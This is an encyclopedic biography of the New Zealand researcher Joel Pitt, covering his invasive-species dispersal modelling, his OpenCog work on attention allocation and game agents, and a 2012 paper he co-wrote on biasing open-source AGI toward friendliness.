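# Joel Pitt, New Zealand researcher and OpenCog developer

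## Education and a model of how invasive species spread (to 2009)

Joel Pitt is a New Zealand scientist and software engineer who worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and act across most kinds of task rather than just one. Pitt is mentioned mainly in connection with OpenCog, an open-source software framework for building AGI, launched in 2008 and led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel and Pitt also wrote a 2012 paper on how to make AGI more likely to treat people well. Pitt came to AGI from ecology, with a doctorate on how invading insects spread across a country.

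The doctorate is the best documented part of Pitt's education. Pitt submitted the thesis, *Modelling the Spread of Invasive Species Across Heterogeneous Landscapes* (2008), to Lincoln University in New Zealand. In it, Pitt thanks Sue Worner for enthusiasm and support over four years of study. Worner also co-wrote both journal papers that came out of the work, which would fit a supervisor, though Pitt does not use that title for Worner. Pitt credits no funder, and describes the programming skills behind the thesis as self-taught from a young age. An online profile lists a computer science degree from the University of Canterbury, but no firmer source confirms it. *An interesting (and extremely useful) character turns up* (2012), a profile by Dragonfly, a New Zealand firm where Pitt later did contract work, mentions only the PhD, in a field the firm calls "eco-informatics".

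### The problem

New Zealand's native plants and animals evolved in isolation, which trade has ended. Over half a million sea containers, which can carry stowaway species, reached the country in 2004–2005, 57% more than five years earlier. Pitt cites a rule of thumb from the ecologists Williamson and Fitter that about a tenth of introduced species establish themselves and about a tenth of those become pests. Agencies can't afford to fight every arrival, so they have to decide quickly which ones to fight and where.

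That decision depends partly on how fast the species spreads. Pitt told Dragonfly that people had "generally looked at the eventual distribution of an invasive species", whereas the thesis covered how a species spreads from first arrival to that final range, and how long this takes. Treatment is probably pointless if a species spreads fast, unless somebody detects it very early. It may be worth the money if the species spreads slowly, and managers can use a forecast of the route to decide where to put traps.

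That account, given four years later, leaves out half of the earlier literature. Ecologists had been calculating rates of spread for decades, as Pitt's thesis describes at length. To get equations they could solve, they usually assumed a uniform environment, sometimes only a one-dimensional line. This simplification can change a model's outcome as well as make it less precise. Pitt cites a model in which a patchy invasion survives on a two-dimensional surface but dies out on the equivalent line. Habitat maps represented the land realistically but didn't show how a species spread over time, so Pitt planned to run the spread models on them.

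### How MDiG works

The result was MDiG, short for Modular Dispersal in GIS. It runs inside GRASS, an open-source geographic information system (GIS), which is software that stores and analyses data by location. MDiG divides the land into a grid of square cells. One map records either whether the species is present in each cell or its population count there. Another can record habitat suitability as the probability that a population in each cell survives to the next time step.

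A controller program reads a file that lists the modules to run and the number of time steps. It hands the map of the species to the first module, which changes the map and hands it back, and the controller passes the new version to the next module. After the last one the clock moves on a step and the cycle starts again. Pitt built four modules for the biology, and a user can include each of them once, several times or not at all:

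1. Local spread moves the species into neighbouring cells. The user sets which of the surrounding cells count as neighbours. In a yes-or-no model, every neighbour of an occupied cell becomes occupied.
2. Long-distance spread produces jumps. For each occupied cell the module draws a number of jumps from a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often rare independent events occur, with an average that Pitt calls λ. It then draws a distance and a random compass direction for each jump. A jump too short to leave its own cell has no effect.
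3. Growth updates the population count, where the model keeps one. Pitt supplied six equations. In the simplest, the logistic, next year's population is N + rN(1 − N/K), where N is this year's population, r the growth rate and K the number the cell can support, so growth slows as N approaches K.
4. Survival brings in the landscape. For each occupied cell the module draws a random number between 0 and 1, and empties the cell if the number exceeds the survival probability there. Insects can land in a cold forest, but they seldom last.

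Because chance strongly affects each run, MDiG repeats the simulation many times and calculates the share of runs in which each cell is occupied by a given year. If ants occupy a cell by 2003 in 30 of 100 runs, that cell scores 0.3. Pitt calls the resulting map an occupancy envelope, and a manager can trim it by ignoring cells that score below a threshold such as 0.05.

Much depends on the distances in the long-distance module. They come from a dispersal kernel, a probability distribution of how far an organism, or a new colony, travels from its source. For the main case study Pitt chose the Cauchy kernel. If only distance matters and not direction, its density at distance x is 2 / (πd[1 + (x/d)²]), where d is the distance that half of all jumps fall short of. The share of jumps that go beyond x is then 1 − (2/π)·arctan(x/d). An exponential kernel with the same halfway distance leaves a share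 of 2^(−x/d). The two look much alike close to the source and part company further out:

| Jumps longer than | Cauchy kernel | Exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 2d | 29.5% | 25% |
| 5d | 12.6% | 3.1% |
| 10d | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 50d | 1.3% | less than one in 10¹⁵ |

Statisticians call a distribution like the Cauchy fat-tailed. The tail matters in an invasion because a colony that lands far ahead of the others becomes a source of new jumps. About one jump in eighty goes as far as fifty times the usual distance with a Cauchy kernel, compared with almost none with an exponential kernel. After a few hundred jumps, several colonies have probably already landed that far away.

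### Behaviour on uniform ground

Before using real maps, Pitt tested the modules on featureless land, where he could check the results against predictions from mathematical theory. For these tests, he used a more general kernel with an adjustable tail and left out population growth.

Pitt tested whether the size of the grid cells affects the outcome. Ideally it would not, since cells are only a computational convenience. He ran 1,200 simulations with six cell widths, from 1 to 20 units, and four versions of the kernel. The coarsest grid always gave the smallest invaded area, but the largest came from cells 4 or 5 units wide, not from the finest grid. Two opposing effects seem to explain this. Short jumps that stay within a large cell don't extend the invaded area. But when a jump just crosses the border of a large cell, the whole cell counts as invaded and the next jumps start from its centre,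 so the species advances farther than it jumped. Pitt left the exact relationship to further work.

Pitt also took this result as evidence against an older view that the number of separate colonies affects the rate of spread more than their size does. The result gives only limited support for this conclusion because, as Pitt concedes in the thesis, the effect comes from dividing continuous land into squares and would carry over only to species whose habitat is actually patchy. It better supports a warning to anyone who runs such models that changing the grid can change a forecast of spread.

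Two researchers with the same data could also disagree about whether an invasion is accelerating because they measured its speed differently. Theory predicts that an invasion front settles to a constant speed when the kernel's tail is exponential or thinner, and keeps accelerating when the tail is fatter. Testing this requires locating the front, which is difficult when colonies lie scattered far beyond the main population. Pitt compared four methods. The average distance of occupied cells from the origin accelerated for every shape of tail, including those for which theory predicts a constant speed. The distance of the furthest cell showed no acceleration even for the fattest tail. An established method, which places the boundary so as to misclassify as few cells as possible, did show the fattest-tailed invasion speeding up. Pitt's own method draws rings around the origin, works out how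 densely the species fills each ring, and puts the front where the density changes most from one ring to the next. Its results were close to those of the established method, except on the coarsest grid, where it could not find the front. These runs lasted only 25 steps, and some of the acceleration might have died away in longer ones.

The last of these findings was that the lag that often precedes an invasion's rapid phase can occur without any variation in habitat. Some ecologists had attributed the lag to the environment, suggesting that a species spreads quickly only once suitable habitat appears or the right conditions happen to coincide. Pitt's simulation produced a lag on uniform land, because at first there were few places for jumps to start from. If every occupied cell sends out one successful jump per step, a single cell becomes 32 after five steps and about 33,000 after fifteen.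 When Pitt confined the species to a region of 40,000 cells, the curve took on the familiar S shape, slow at first, then steep, then flat as the space ran out. Because the simulated land was uniform, this result cannot show whether habitat held back any particular species.

### The Argentine ant in New Zealand

Pitt tested the model on a real invasion, that of the Argentine ant (*Linepithema humile*) in New Zealand, because it was well recorded and there had been little human interference. The ant was first found in January 1990 at Mt Smart in Auckland, a site of that year's Commonwealth Games. Nobody tried to control it because it already seemed well established. By 2005 it had spread to much of the North Island and parts of the South Island.

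The ant also suits a model with two kinds of movement. Its queens walk to new nests with workers rather than flying off to found colonies, and a population expands in this way by about 150 metres a year. All faster spread happens when the ants are carried in cargo, cars and pot plants, over distances roughly a thousand times greater. Pitt notes that on foot alone, the ants would not have got more than two kilometres from their first sites in the 15 years of the study.

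Pitt estimated the jump distances from United States records of the ant, which go back to 1891, and kept the New Zealand locations for checking the forecasts. The entomologist Andrew Suarez provided the American data, which give the year the ant was first found in each county. For every new county, Pitt measured the distance to the nearest one already infested. This tends to underestimate the jump distances, since the ants may have come from further away, but measuring from the original point of entry overestimates them by more. In the Cauchy kernel fitted to these distances, half of the jumps are shorter than about 84 kilometres. The average was 0.298 jumps per occupied site per year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.199 to 0.428.

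The American sites are whole counties, while the New Zealand model applies the same jump rate to every occupied cell of 150 by 150 metres. Because local spread keeps adding cells, the number of sources should grow faster in the model than in the data. Pitt acknowledges this problem and assumes that colonies lost to poor habitat roughly make up for it, but he does not test that assumption separately in the thesis.

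The habitat map combined land cover with temperature. The ant needs about 445 degree-days above 15.9°C to develop from egg to adult. Degree-days add up how far and for how long the temperature exceeds that threshold. Pitt sorted the North Island into classes and gave each an annual survival probability: 100% for highly suitable land, 80% for moderate, 50% for low, and 10% for land that was unsuitable or too cold. No data existed to support those percentages, and Pitt calls them the biggest assumption in the model.

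Pitt ran the model 100 times for each of nine combinations of jump distance and jump rate, which took about a week on one desktop computer. He then compared the occupancy envelopes with 254 records of the ant in New Zealand. Depending on the year and the settings, between 40 and 70% of the known sites fell inside the predicted area. This percentage started high, when all the known sites lay close to the origin, and dropped to about 40% by 1993–1994 before it recovered. Some of the later change had more to do with survey effort than with the ants' spread, since a national survey in 2001 produced 101 of the 254 records, and many of those colonies must have been older.

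To put that percentage in context, Pitt compared the simulation with the simplest alternative available, a circle around the first sites whose radius grows by the same amount each year. In the early years the circle often did as well as the simulation or better. The result also depended on the cut-off used to trim the simulation's envelope. With a 5% cut-off the simulation did better than the circle in all but one year, but with stricter cut-offs it did worse until near the end of the period. Pitt attributes the weak early results to chance. A young invasion depends on a few random jumps, so the runs differ widely and their average is a poor guide to what actually happened. As the jumps accumulate, the runs converge on the suitable land and the map becomes informative.

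However, Pitt set the circle's growth rate so that it would cover about the same total area as the simulation. The comparison therefore tested whether the simulation predicted spread in the right places, but not whether it got the overall speed right.

The model correctly marked several infested areas as high-risk, including Whangarei, Hamilton and Great Barrier Island. It also marked the Hauraki Plains, where nobody had recorded the ant, which was either a false alarm or a population still to be found. Its clearest failure was in the south of the North Island. People had been finding ants there since 2000, but none of the 900 runs reached the area. Pitt blames the wide belt of poor habitat in between and the absence of roads and railways from the model, since the real ants probably came from Auckland by road or rail. The survival scheme may have added to the problem, because it gave cold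 cells a 10% survival rate even if they contained buildings. Pitt notes elsewhere that these ants survive in cold districts by living in heated buildings.

The jump rate was the more important of the two fitted numbers. Raising it to the top of its confidence interval sped up the invasion markedly, because each extra early colony produces further jumps. Longer jumps usually made the invaded area smaller, because the simulation discards jumps that end outside the North Island. With the fitted kernel, about 6% of jumps exceed 840 kilometres, which is far enough to leave the island from Auckland in any direction.

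### The journal papers

An earlier paper dealt with the gypsy moth, which had not yet settled in New Zealand. *Risk assessment of the gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar (L), in New Zealand* (Pitt, Régnière and Worner, 2006) appeared online in November 2006 and in the *International Journal of Biometeorology* in 2007. It applied a North American model of the moth's life cycle to New Zealand weather and elevation data to predict where it would be warm enough, at the right times of year, for the moth to hatch, mature and lay eggs on a stable annual schedule. The model predicted that the moth could live in most of the North Island and on the northern coasts of the South Island, and that a warmer climate would make more of the south suitable. Its results for the Canadian Maritimes matched where the moth lives there, which gives the New Zealand forecast some support. The paper did not estimate how fast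 the moth would spread. Pitt reprinted it as an appendix to the thesis because MDiG's survival module needs maps of where a species could live.

After the doctorate, Pitt published the ant study in *Ecological Applications* as *Predicting Argentine ant spread over the heterogeneous landscape* (Pitt, Worner and Suarez, 2009), with the supplier of the American records as a co-author. Pitt returned to the subject once more with Worner, working on a broader framework published as *A modeling framework for the establishment and spread of invasive species* (Lustig, Worner and colleagues, 2017). By 2009, however, Pitt's main interest had moved to OpenCog, which Pitt had begun working on part-time in 2008, the year of the thesis.

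## Building OpenCog with Ben Goertzel (2008 to 2011)

Pitt began working on AI while still finishing the doctoral thesis, although Dragonfly places the move after the doctorate. According to *The Open Cognition Project*, the front page of OpenCog's wiki, the Singularity Institute, an American nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began funding two people to work on OpenCog in January 2008: Gustavo Gama as a full-time systems engineer and Pitt as a part-time developer. Neither account explains how Pitt came to work with Goertzel.

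Much of OpenCog's code came from a proprietary AI engine built by Goertzel's company, Novamente, which released parts of it as open source. An announcement from October 2010 calls Pitt an OpenCog "cofounder". The wiki supports a narrower description of him as one of the first two developers whose funding it mentions. It names the Singularity Institute and Novamente as the founding sponsors.

### Who employed Pitt

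*Economic Attention Networks*, a 2009 conference paper by Ikle, Pitt and colleagues, names both sponsors in its heading, which lists four authors and then their affiliations in one unbroken line. If the affiliations follow the order of the authors, Pitt belonged only to the Singularity Institute, and Novamente appears because Goertzel belonged to both. This reading fits the wiki entry.

Pitt's work on OpenCog was also part-time in practice. In May 2008 Pitt apologised to Goertzel for a late update, explaining that "juggling between contracts" had left no full day for OpenCog (*Re: belated update*, 2008). In August another contract took up most of a week. It is less clear who paid Pitt between the 2009 paper and the end of 2010. In February 2010 Pitt signed messages as "OpenCog Developer" and named no employer. From November 2010 Pitt had a post at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, and the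 2011 papers give that affiliation.

### The framework and Pitt's work on it

OpenCog stores its knowledge in the AtomSpace, a network of nodes and links that developers call Atoms. A node might represent a chair, and a link might record that chairs tend to stand near tables. Links can also point to other links. A program called the CogServer holds the AtomSpace and divides processor time among MindAgents, separate processes that each perform one kind of operation on the Atoms. Some draw inferences using Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a set of rules for reasoning from uncertain statements. Others use MOSES, which finds useful procedures by evolutionary search. This design would have been familiar to Pitt, since MDiG also had a controller that ran separate modules on shared data.

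In August and September 2008, Pitt worked on moving PLN, one of the parts still to be transferred, from Novamente to OpenCog. One difficulty was that Novamente's inference code could force the creation of a new Atom when adding one to the store, an option OpenCog no longer supported. Pitt's design notes, *Re: PLN status?* (2008), propose an intermediate layer that would give the inference code its own references to Atoms and match each one to a real Atom and a marker for the inference tree it belonged to.

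Pitt had help from Cesar Marcondes, a student in Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software. In Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), Goertzel wrote that Marcondes, working with Pitt, "made a lot of progress" on the port, which suggests it was not yet complete. Enough of the port worked for Pitt to try some inference. A post in OpenCog's blog feed on Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects, describes tests in which PLN inferred indirect associations between words from direct ones mined from text. For example, the system might connect "nurse" with "surgeon" because both are associated with "hospital". The post calls the data "very simple", so the tests checked the ported code more than they showed that PLN could reason about anything difficult.

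Pitt had a smaller part in OpenCog's command shell than his 2008 proposal might suggest. After visiting Maryland to discuss inference and attention with Goertzel, he proposed a Python shell for inspecting and changing the AtomSpace in *OpenCog Shell* (2008), a message to the developers' list. Novamente had a shell, but adding commands to it was difficult. The first reply pointed out that developers could already type commands to the server over telnet, a basic remote connection. In *Re: OpenCog Shell* (2008), a developer who preferred the language Scheme said he or she had written a very simple interface in a couple of days. Pitt added colour to the telnet shell's output in September 2010, according to Wigmore's *OpenCog Recap #6* (2010). That month he was also setting up a server to build and test the code automatically, improving the web interface and giving a talk about OpenCog in Wellington.

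Pitt spent a lot of his remaining work helping other people. He started a "cookbook" of common programming tasks so that Summer of Code students could learn the code faster, and added pages to the wiki. When a British student asked about a summer project in Pritchard's thread *Web-Scale Semantic Parsing* (2010), Pitt replied the same day and named the AtomSpace and CogServer as the concepts to learn first. He later suggested extending an existing web crawler, which the student could connect to the AtomSpace through a web interface that Pitt had written.

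### Economic Attention Networks

Pitt's best-documented technical work at OpenCog was on attention allocation, which means deciding which Atoms should get processor time and which should stay in memory. The project's record for the task, *Economic Attention Allocation*, lists Pitt's username as the drafter, the person assigned and the person who completed it. The 2009 paper describes the result, the Economic Attention Network (ECAN). The paper lists Matthew Ikle first, but the publisher's record lists Pitt first, so the order of names doesn't reliably show who did what.

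Ikle and colleagues begin with a result by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. If intelligence means achieving complex goals, very simple programs can be as intelligent as anyone likes, given enough computing power. They conclude that the difficulty of AGI is coping with limited time and memory. This may not be the whole difficulty, but an inference process that faces thousands of possible next steps does need some way to choose among them.

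ECAN gives every Atom a short-term importance (STI) value, which represents how urgently it needs processing, and a long-term importance (LTI) value, which represents how much it is worth keeping in memory. STI and LTI act as separate currencies. The total amount of each stays constant unless the controller creates or removes some, so an Atom can gain only if another Atom or the central fund loses. Total activation in an ordinary neural network isn't fixed in this way. The Atoms with the highest STI make up the attentional focus, and the equations treat them differently from the rest.

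The CogServer acts as a central bank. When a MindAgent finds an Atom useful, it sends the Atom a stimulus, and the bank pays out currency as wages. The bank then collects rent. In each cycle an Atom's STI, s, becomes s − rent + wages. For an Atom with positive STI the rent is

Rent × max(0, ln(20s / M) / 2)

where M is the recent maximum STI and Rent is a parameter. An Atom with zero or negative STI pays nothing. With M at 100 and Rent at 1, the charges are:

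| Atom's STI | Rent per cycle | Rent as a share of STI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 1.15 | 2.3% |
| 25 | 0.80 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 3.5% |
| 5 or below | 0 | 0% |

Rent rises with an Atom's short-term importance (STI), but less than proportionally. Doubling the STI adds only about 0.35 to the rent, so an Atom with an STI of 100 loses a smaller share of it than one with an STI of 10. An Atom whose STI is no more than a twentieth of the recent maximum loses none to rent.

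In the memory experiments, wages depend on a cue, a pattern that marks some Atoms as active. The printed formula divides one sum equally among the Atoms in the cue and an equal sum among all the others. If the cue contains 10 of 100 Atoms, each of those 10 earns nine times as much as an Atom outside it. If it contains 50, all Atoms earn the same, so the rule singles out the Atoms in the cue only when patterns are small. Ikle and colleagues add that wages rise with STI. Under this formula that can be true only indirectly, because Atoms that often appear in cues accumulate more STI.

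Importance also moves between Atoms along two kinds of link. A Hebbian link from A to B stores the probability that B is in the attentional focus when A is, and an inverse Hebbian link stores the probability that B is not. ECAN updates these probabilities by multiplying the two Atoms' STI, each scaled by the recent extremes. Two Atoms that have high STI at the same time therefore become associated, but if one has positive STI and the other negative, the link shifts towards the inverse kind.

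During diffusion, an Atom passes part of its STI to its neighbours in proportion to the link values, up to a limit called MaxSpread. If the limit is 0.5 and an Atom has links of 0.6 and 0.4 to two neighbours, the link values add up to 1, so ECAN halves them. The neighbours receive 30% and 20% of the Atom's STI, and the Atom keeps the other half.

In one version only Atoms in the attentional focus diffuse. The other makes it a matter of chance, with the probability

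[tanh(shape × (s − boundary)) + 1] / 2

An Atom at the boundary of the focus diffuses half the time. With shape at 0.1, an Atom 10 units above the boundary diffuses about 88% of the time, and one 10 units below it about 12%. If the total currency leaves its intended range, ECAN can adjust the rent and charge every Atom the same tax. LTI follows equations of the same form, and the system regularly forgets a fixed percentage of the links with the lowest LTI.

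### Convergence and memory

The aim was to find out whether such a network could work as an associative memory, which recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy. The standard comparison is the Hopfield network, a simple neural network that settles into one of its stored patterns when given a noisy cue. For ECAN to do the same, its values must settle too.

Ikle and colleagues state a theorem that the dynamics converge to a fixed point for suitable settings of the tanh function. In their proof, they apply the rent and wage step and then the tanh function to one Atom, and argue that repeating this always leads to the same value if the shape value is between 0 and 2 (when M is 100). But the tanh function gives the probability that an Atom will diffuse, not the STI it has afterwards. The proof also leaves out the diffusion between Atoms, which is how they influence one another. So it doesn't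 establish that a whole network settles, or that it would settle on the right memory.

A second variant pursues convergence more directly. It tracks the average gap between what each Atom receives and pays, then gives welfare to Atoms in deficit and taxes those in surplus, so that the gap tends to shrink until no Atom makes a profit or a loss. The paper outlines why this should work and leaves the proof for later. It also notes that it may not always be desirable for a system's attention to settle.

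Pitt had been running memory experiments since at least May 2008, using a program that made OpenCog imitate a Hopfield network. The program added links at random, so a single run could do badly by chance. Pitt therefore repeated the runs and plotted the spread of the results, much as in the ant simulations. Networks of 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 nodes fairly reliably improved a damaged cue, but Pitt called the 10 by 10 ones "still a bit erratic". In August Goertzel suggested handing the work to a volunteer, since the foundations were done. Pitt offered to mentor one, with shared authorship if the work led to a paper.

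The 2009 paper reported a more encouraging result. ECAN could generally retrieve a comparable number of memories accurately to a Hopfield network with the same number of nodes and links, provided each memory fitted inside the attentional focus. Memories in a typical Hopfield experiment involve 20 to 50% of the nodes. The paper predicts that OpenCog's would be ten to a hundred times smaller, or between 20 and 500 nodes in a network of 10,000. Smaller memories fit more easily, but someone still has to tune the focus to their size. The paper gives no capacity figures and defers the detailed results to a later publication, so a reader can't judge how close the match was.

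Ikle and colleagues also put off the experiments that mattered most for OpenCog, which would test whether ECAN helps other processes choose what to work on. They planned for PLN to favour inference steps whose Atoms had high STI, and then to reward the Atoms in steps that proved useful. Diffusion would raise the importance of related Atoms, making PLN more likely to pick them next. They thought it "intuitively clear" that this would be valuable, and named systematic tests as a research priority.

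Later tests gave little support to that intuition. In *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation* (2014), Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues ran PLN and ECAN together on two standard problems. PLN handled both adequately, and ECAN added little in these preliminary results. Two problems are too few to settle the question, particularly if they are small enough for PLN to solve without guidance. But basic tests of ECAN were still being planned in January 2017, when Goertzel proposed in *Thoughts on ECAN testing, weak links, etc.* that the system read articles about insects and about poisons to see whether Atoms related to insecticide would enter the attentional focus.

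OpenCog now lists the two cognitive components that took up much of Pitt's time, the attention component and PLN, among its "fossils", abandoned experiments that its developers describe as educational but ultimately "unworkable". The developers also say the experiments validated some design ideas and left parts worth salvaging. What has lasted from Pitt's years is mostly infrastructure. As of 2025, the AtomSpace remains in active use, as does the CogServer, now a network server through which several AtomSpaces can share data. SingularityNET is developing a successor system, OpenCog Hyperon.

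### The Hong Kong team

Meanwhile, OpenCog's developers had been working on using the system to control virtual characters and robots. One early application was a virtual dog that could learn tricks by imitation and reward. *Embodied NLP* describes the dog's control system, the PetBrain, and work to adapt it to humanoid robots. Pitt co-wrote *OpenCogBot* (2010), a conference paper on using OpenCog to control virtual agents and humanoid robots. By September 2010, the project had a video of a Nao, a small humanoid robot, navigating under OpenCog's control.

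Pitt moved to Hong Kong to work on a larger project on virtual characters. Dragonfly dates the move to 2011, but the announcement of 26 October 2010, which survives in LittleSis' *M-Lab Hong Kong Polytechnic University and OpenCog Foundation have/had a generic relationship*, says Pitt had already moved there to be technical lead. Gino Yu and Wilson Yuen of Hong Kong Polytechnic University's M-Lab had overall charge of the two-year project, and Goertzel oversaw the AI. The progress report *OpenCog Hong Kong Project* (May 2011) gives November 2010 as Pitt's start date and says that Pitt managed the team and did AI and game programming.

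According to the same report, the Hong Kong government supplied 90% of the project's main budget, which went mostly on salaries, including the team leader's. Novamente owed the other 10%, about $40,000. The first half of that came from a donation by the Jeffrey Epstein Foundation to Humanity+, a transhumanist nonprofit, which passed it on. The report was prepared for the foundation and mentions Pitt only as team leader.

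The team chose a world of blocks modelled on the game Minecraft. The team's character was supposed to watch another character build steps to reach something high up, then work out that steps might help in a different place. If there was nothing to build with, it was supposed to look for another way up. Longer-term aims included building shelters and bridges and explaining its actions in simple English. The team wanted the character to learn all this with general methods, from experience and very little human feedback, although a programmer could have scripted any of it for one particular game.

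Pitt later told Dragonfly that the character was to learn how to interact with its environment without any prior knowledge of it. He probably meant knowledge of that particular world, because the team gave the character OpenPsi, a system of emotions and motives based on a psychological theory, and a perception system that turned events in the game into logical statements.

By May 2011 the team had also built a simple planner on top of PLN and software to find recurring patterns, such as "Bob often hits me". Developers could now write MindAgents in Python as well as C++. This was in the spirit of Pitt's shell proposal three years earlier, although the progress report does not credit anyone with the change. The team described these components as working. They hoped to have the steps demonstration ready for a conference that August, but said it might take a month or two longer. The robot character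 had no artwork yet, so a woman in a red dress from an earlier demo stood in for it.

The two main conference papers that followed describe a design more than a result. In *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning*, Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues (2011) hypothesised that different kinds of learning could help each other and so serve as a foundation for AGI. Learning procedures, for example, might draw on learning facts, and vice versa. They discussed how this would work when OpenCog controlled virtual agents and robots. *Integrative General Intelligence for Controlling Game AI in a Minecraft-Like Environment* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, November 2011) presented the block world as a way to test that hypothesis. Its abstract described the test as still to come, and neither abstract reports that the character had learned to build steps.

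## Pitt's published views on making AGI friendly (2010 to 2012)

Pitt's views on where AGI might lead appear in a short election statement from January 2010 and a much longer paper written with Goertzel two years later. Pitt's technical papers on OpenCog dealt with how to build AGI.

### The Humanity+ board

Pitt wrote the statement as a candidate for the board of Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. The organization promotes transhumanism, the view that people should be able to use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. It described itself as an advocate of "the ethical use of technology to expand human capacities", according to Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ Board Elections Open*.

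Pitt's statement in *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010) was mostly about being approachable. Pitt didn't preach about the future to everyone and was in "no overwhelming rush to change things for the sake of change". Pitt wrote that people who talk about advanced technology should try to calm the public because "scared people don't always make the most rational decisions". The statement mentions OpenCog but doesn't discuss whether AGI might be dangerous. Michael Vassar, a rival candidate and president of the Singularity Institute, did write about the risks of scientists' projects.

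In the statement, Pitt also lists a double major in computer science and molecular biology, and names both the Singularity Institute and Novamente as funders of the OpenCog work. Records that link Pitt only to the institute are therefore incomplete. By January 2010, Pitt was referring to that funding in the past tense and choosing between a start-up based on OpenCog and a postdoctoral job in AI, language processing or robotics.

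The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET, 2010) announced on 8 January that the vote would take place the following week and that Goertzel would chair the board that year. The institute also listed Goertzel among its own people. By 22 February Pitt was signing messages as a board member, including those in Pritchard's thread. A post on the blog GigantiCo about a later interim election calls Pitt the board's secretary.

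### Shifting the odds

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) appears to be the only published discussion of AI risk that carries Pitt's name. Goertzel and Pitt asked what developers can do if nobody can guarantee that an AGI will be friendly. They took the term "Friendly AI" from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who uses it for advanced AI that acts with human benefit in mind. The paper came out in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the same institute publishes.

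Goertzel and Pitt took a position between two confident ones. Hugo de Garis had argued that a vastly superior mind would almost certainly not care about people, and Mark Waser that greater intelligence leads to greater cooperation. Goertzel and Pitt also doubted that anyone could design an AGI that was provably friendly, an approach Yudkowsky had discussed. A proof would probably require large advances in mathematics and a formal definition of friendliness, which moral philosophers have never produced. If the proof depended on the AGI's surroundings, it would also require a formal description of the physical world.

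Their alternative was to make AGI "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". However, they also said that nobody can estimate how far their methods would shift the odds, and these two statements don't fit together well. If the chance of a good outcome starts at 1%, a set of methods that triples it has done a great deal and still falls far short of "more likely than not". The proposals were:

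1. Give the AGI the means to hold ethical knowledge in all the forms that people do.
2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction, suited to its stage of development.
3. Build a stable goal system in which a few top goals govern much of its activity.
4. Keep the early rounds of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
5. Connect it to the "Global Brain", the network of people, computers and stored information that the internet joins together.
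6. Help people with opposed views reach a deep consensus that can guide its goals.
7. Create a community of AGIs that can correct a member that goes wrong.
8. Advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together, at a measured pace.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner, not later.

The joint byline shows that Pitt was willing to sign the whole argument, but not which parts he wrote. Several of the main ideas, including the link between memory and ethics and the first version of the blended values, go back to Goertzel's earlier work. Pitt may have contributed the example of New Zealand's police letting the public help draft a new Policing Act on a wiki, and the suggestion that an AGI could consult GIS databases. Both would fit his background, but this is guesswork.

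### Ethics in six kinds of memory

The first proposal rests on the idea that people don't judge right and wrong by reasoning alone. They also compare a situation with earlier ones, feel for others and act from habit. Goertzel and Pitt matched each of these abilities to a kind of memory, and each kind of memory to something in OpenCog:

| Memory | Part in ethics | Counterpart in OpenCog |
|---|---|---|
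| Episodic | Judging a case by similar past cases | Practice scenarios with feedback from a teacher |
| Sensorimotor | Feeling what another person feels | Perception that brings others' emotional states into the attentional focus |
| Declarative | Reasoning about right and wrong | Ethical knowledge in the AtomSpace, used in probabilistic inference |
| Procedural | Good habits, learned by imitation and reward | New programs modelled on ones that did well in similar situations |
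| Attentional | Noticing when ethics matters | Patterns held in the attention networks |
| Intentional | Managing one's own goals | Explicit goals, plus habitual patterns of activity |

Pitt's own work on ECAN relates to the attentional row. Attentional patterns form from what the system has attended to over time and how much this helped its goals. Goertzel and Pitt expected these patterns to fade slowly, so an AGI that learned to behave ethically at the start might resist replacing them with unethical ones later. Slow fading would preserve bad habits equally well, though, so the first lessons would matter a great deal. ECAN was also far from ready for this use, since a disposition to notice moral questions is much harder to store or test for than the small patterns in its published tests.

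The second proposal covers the lessons. A teacher can state a principle, act out a scene, demonstrate an action or point at something, and each method suits a different kind of memory. Goertzel and Pitt thought the order of lessons mattered too, because a lecture on justice would be wasted on an AGI that hadn't yet learned to share with its peers. Teachers would also have to follow their own rules, or the AGI would store a principle that clashed with what it had seen them do. Goertzel and Pitt planned to try this with OpenCog's game characters, with human players as the teachers.

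In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making AGI safe, Sotala, who worked at the former Singularity Institute, and Yampolskiy (2015) included the memory scheme among designs that imitate the human mind. They considered such designs one of the two most promising long-term approaches, possibly easier to build than an AGI that learns human values directly but less reliable. They worried that a small departure from the human pattern could produce values that most people would reject, and they noted that humans have a long record of abusing power. Goertzel and Pitt had already recognized the problem of humans abusing power, which is why they didn't want to copy human motivation. They had no answer to the risk from small departures, and arguably increased it by replacing one of the six parts with something less human.

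### Stable goals

Goertzel and Pitt proposed giving an AGI one or more explicit top goals. People, by contrast, pick up and drop goals, pursue several that conflict, and often misjudge which goal they are pursuing. The AGI would work out subgoals from its top goals, perhaps with some guidance, and these goals would govern "a significant percentage" of its activity. The rest could be spontaneous, as in OpenCog, provided the system checked such behaviour for predicted harm to its goals.

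To keep the top goals stable, they suggested defining each one through a network of related concepts rather than as a simpler numeric target, such as an energy level that the system must keep above a threshold. If somebody deleted a goal from such a network, the surrounding concepts might still steer the system in much the same direction. They also wanted the top goals to include understanding the other top goals better, so that an AGI would try to balance two conflicting goals instead of swinging between them.

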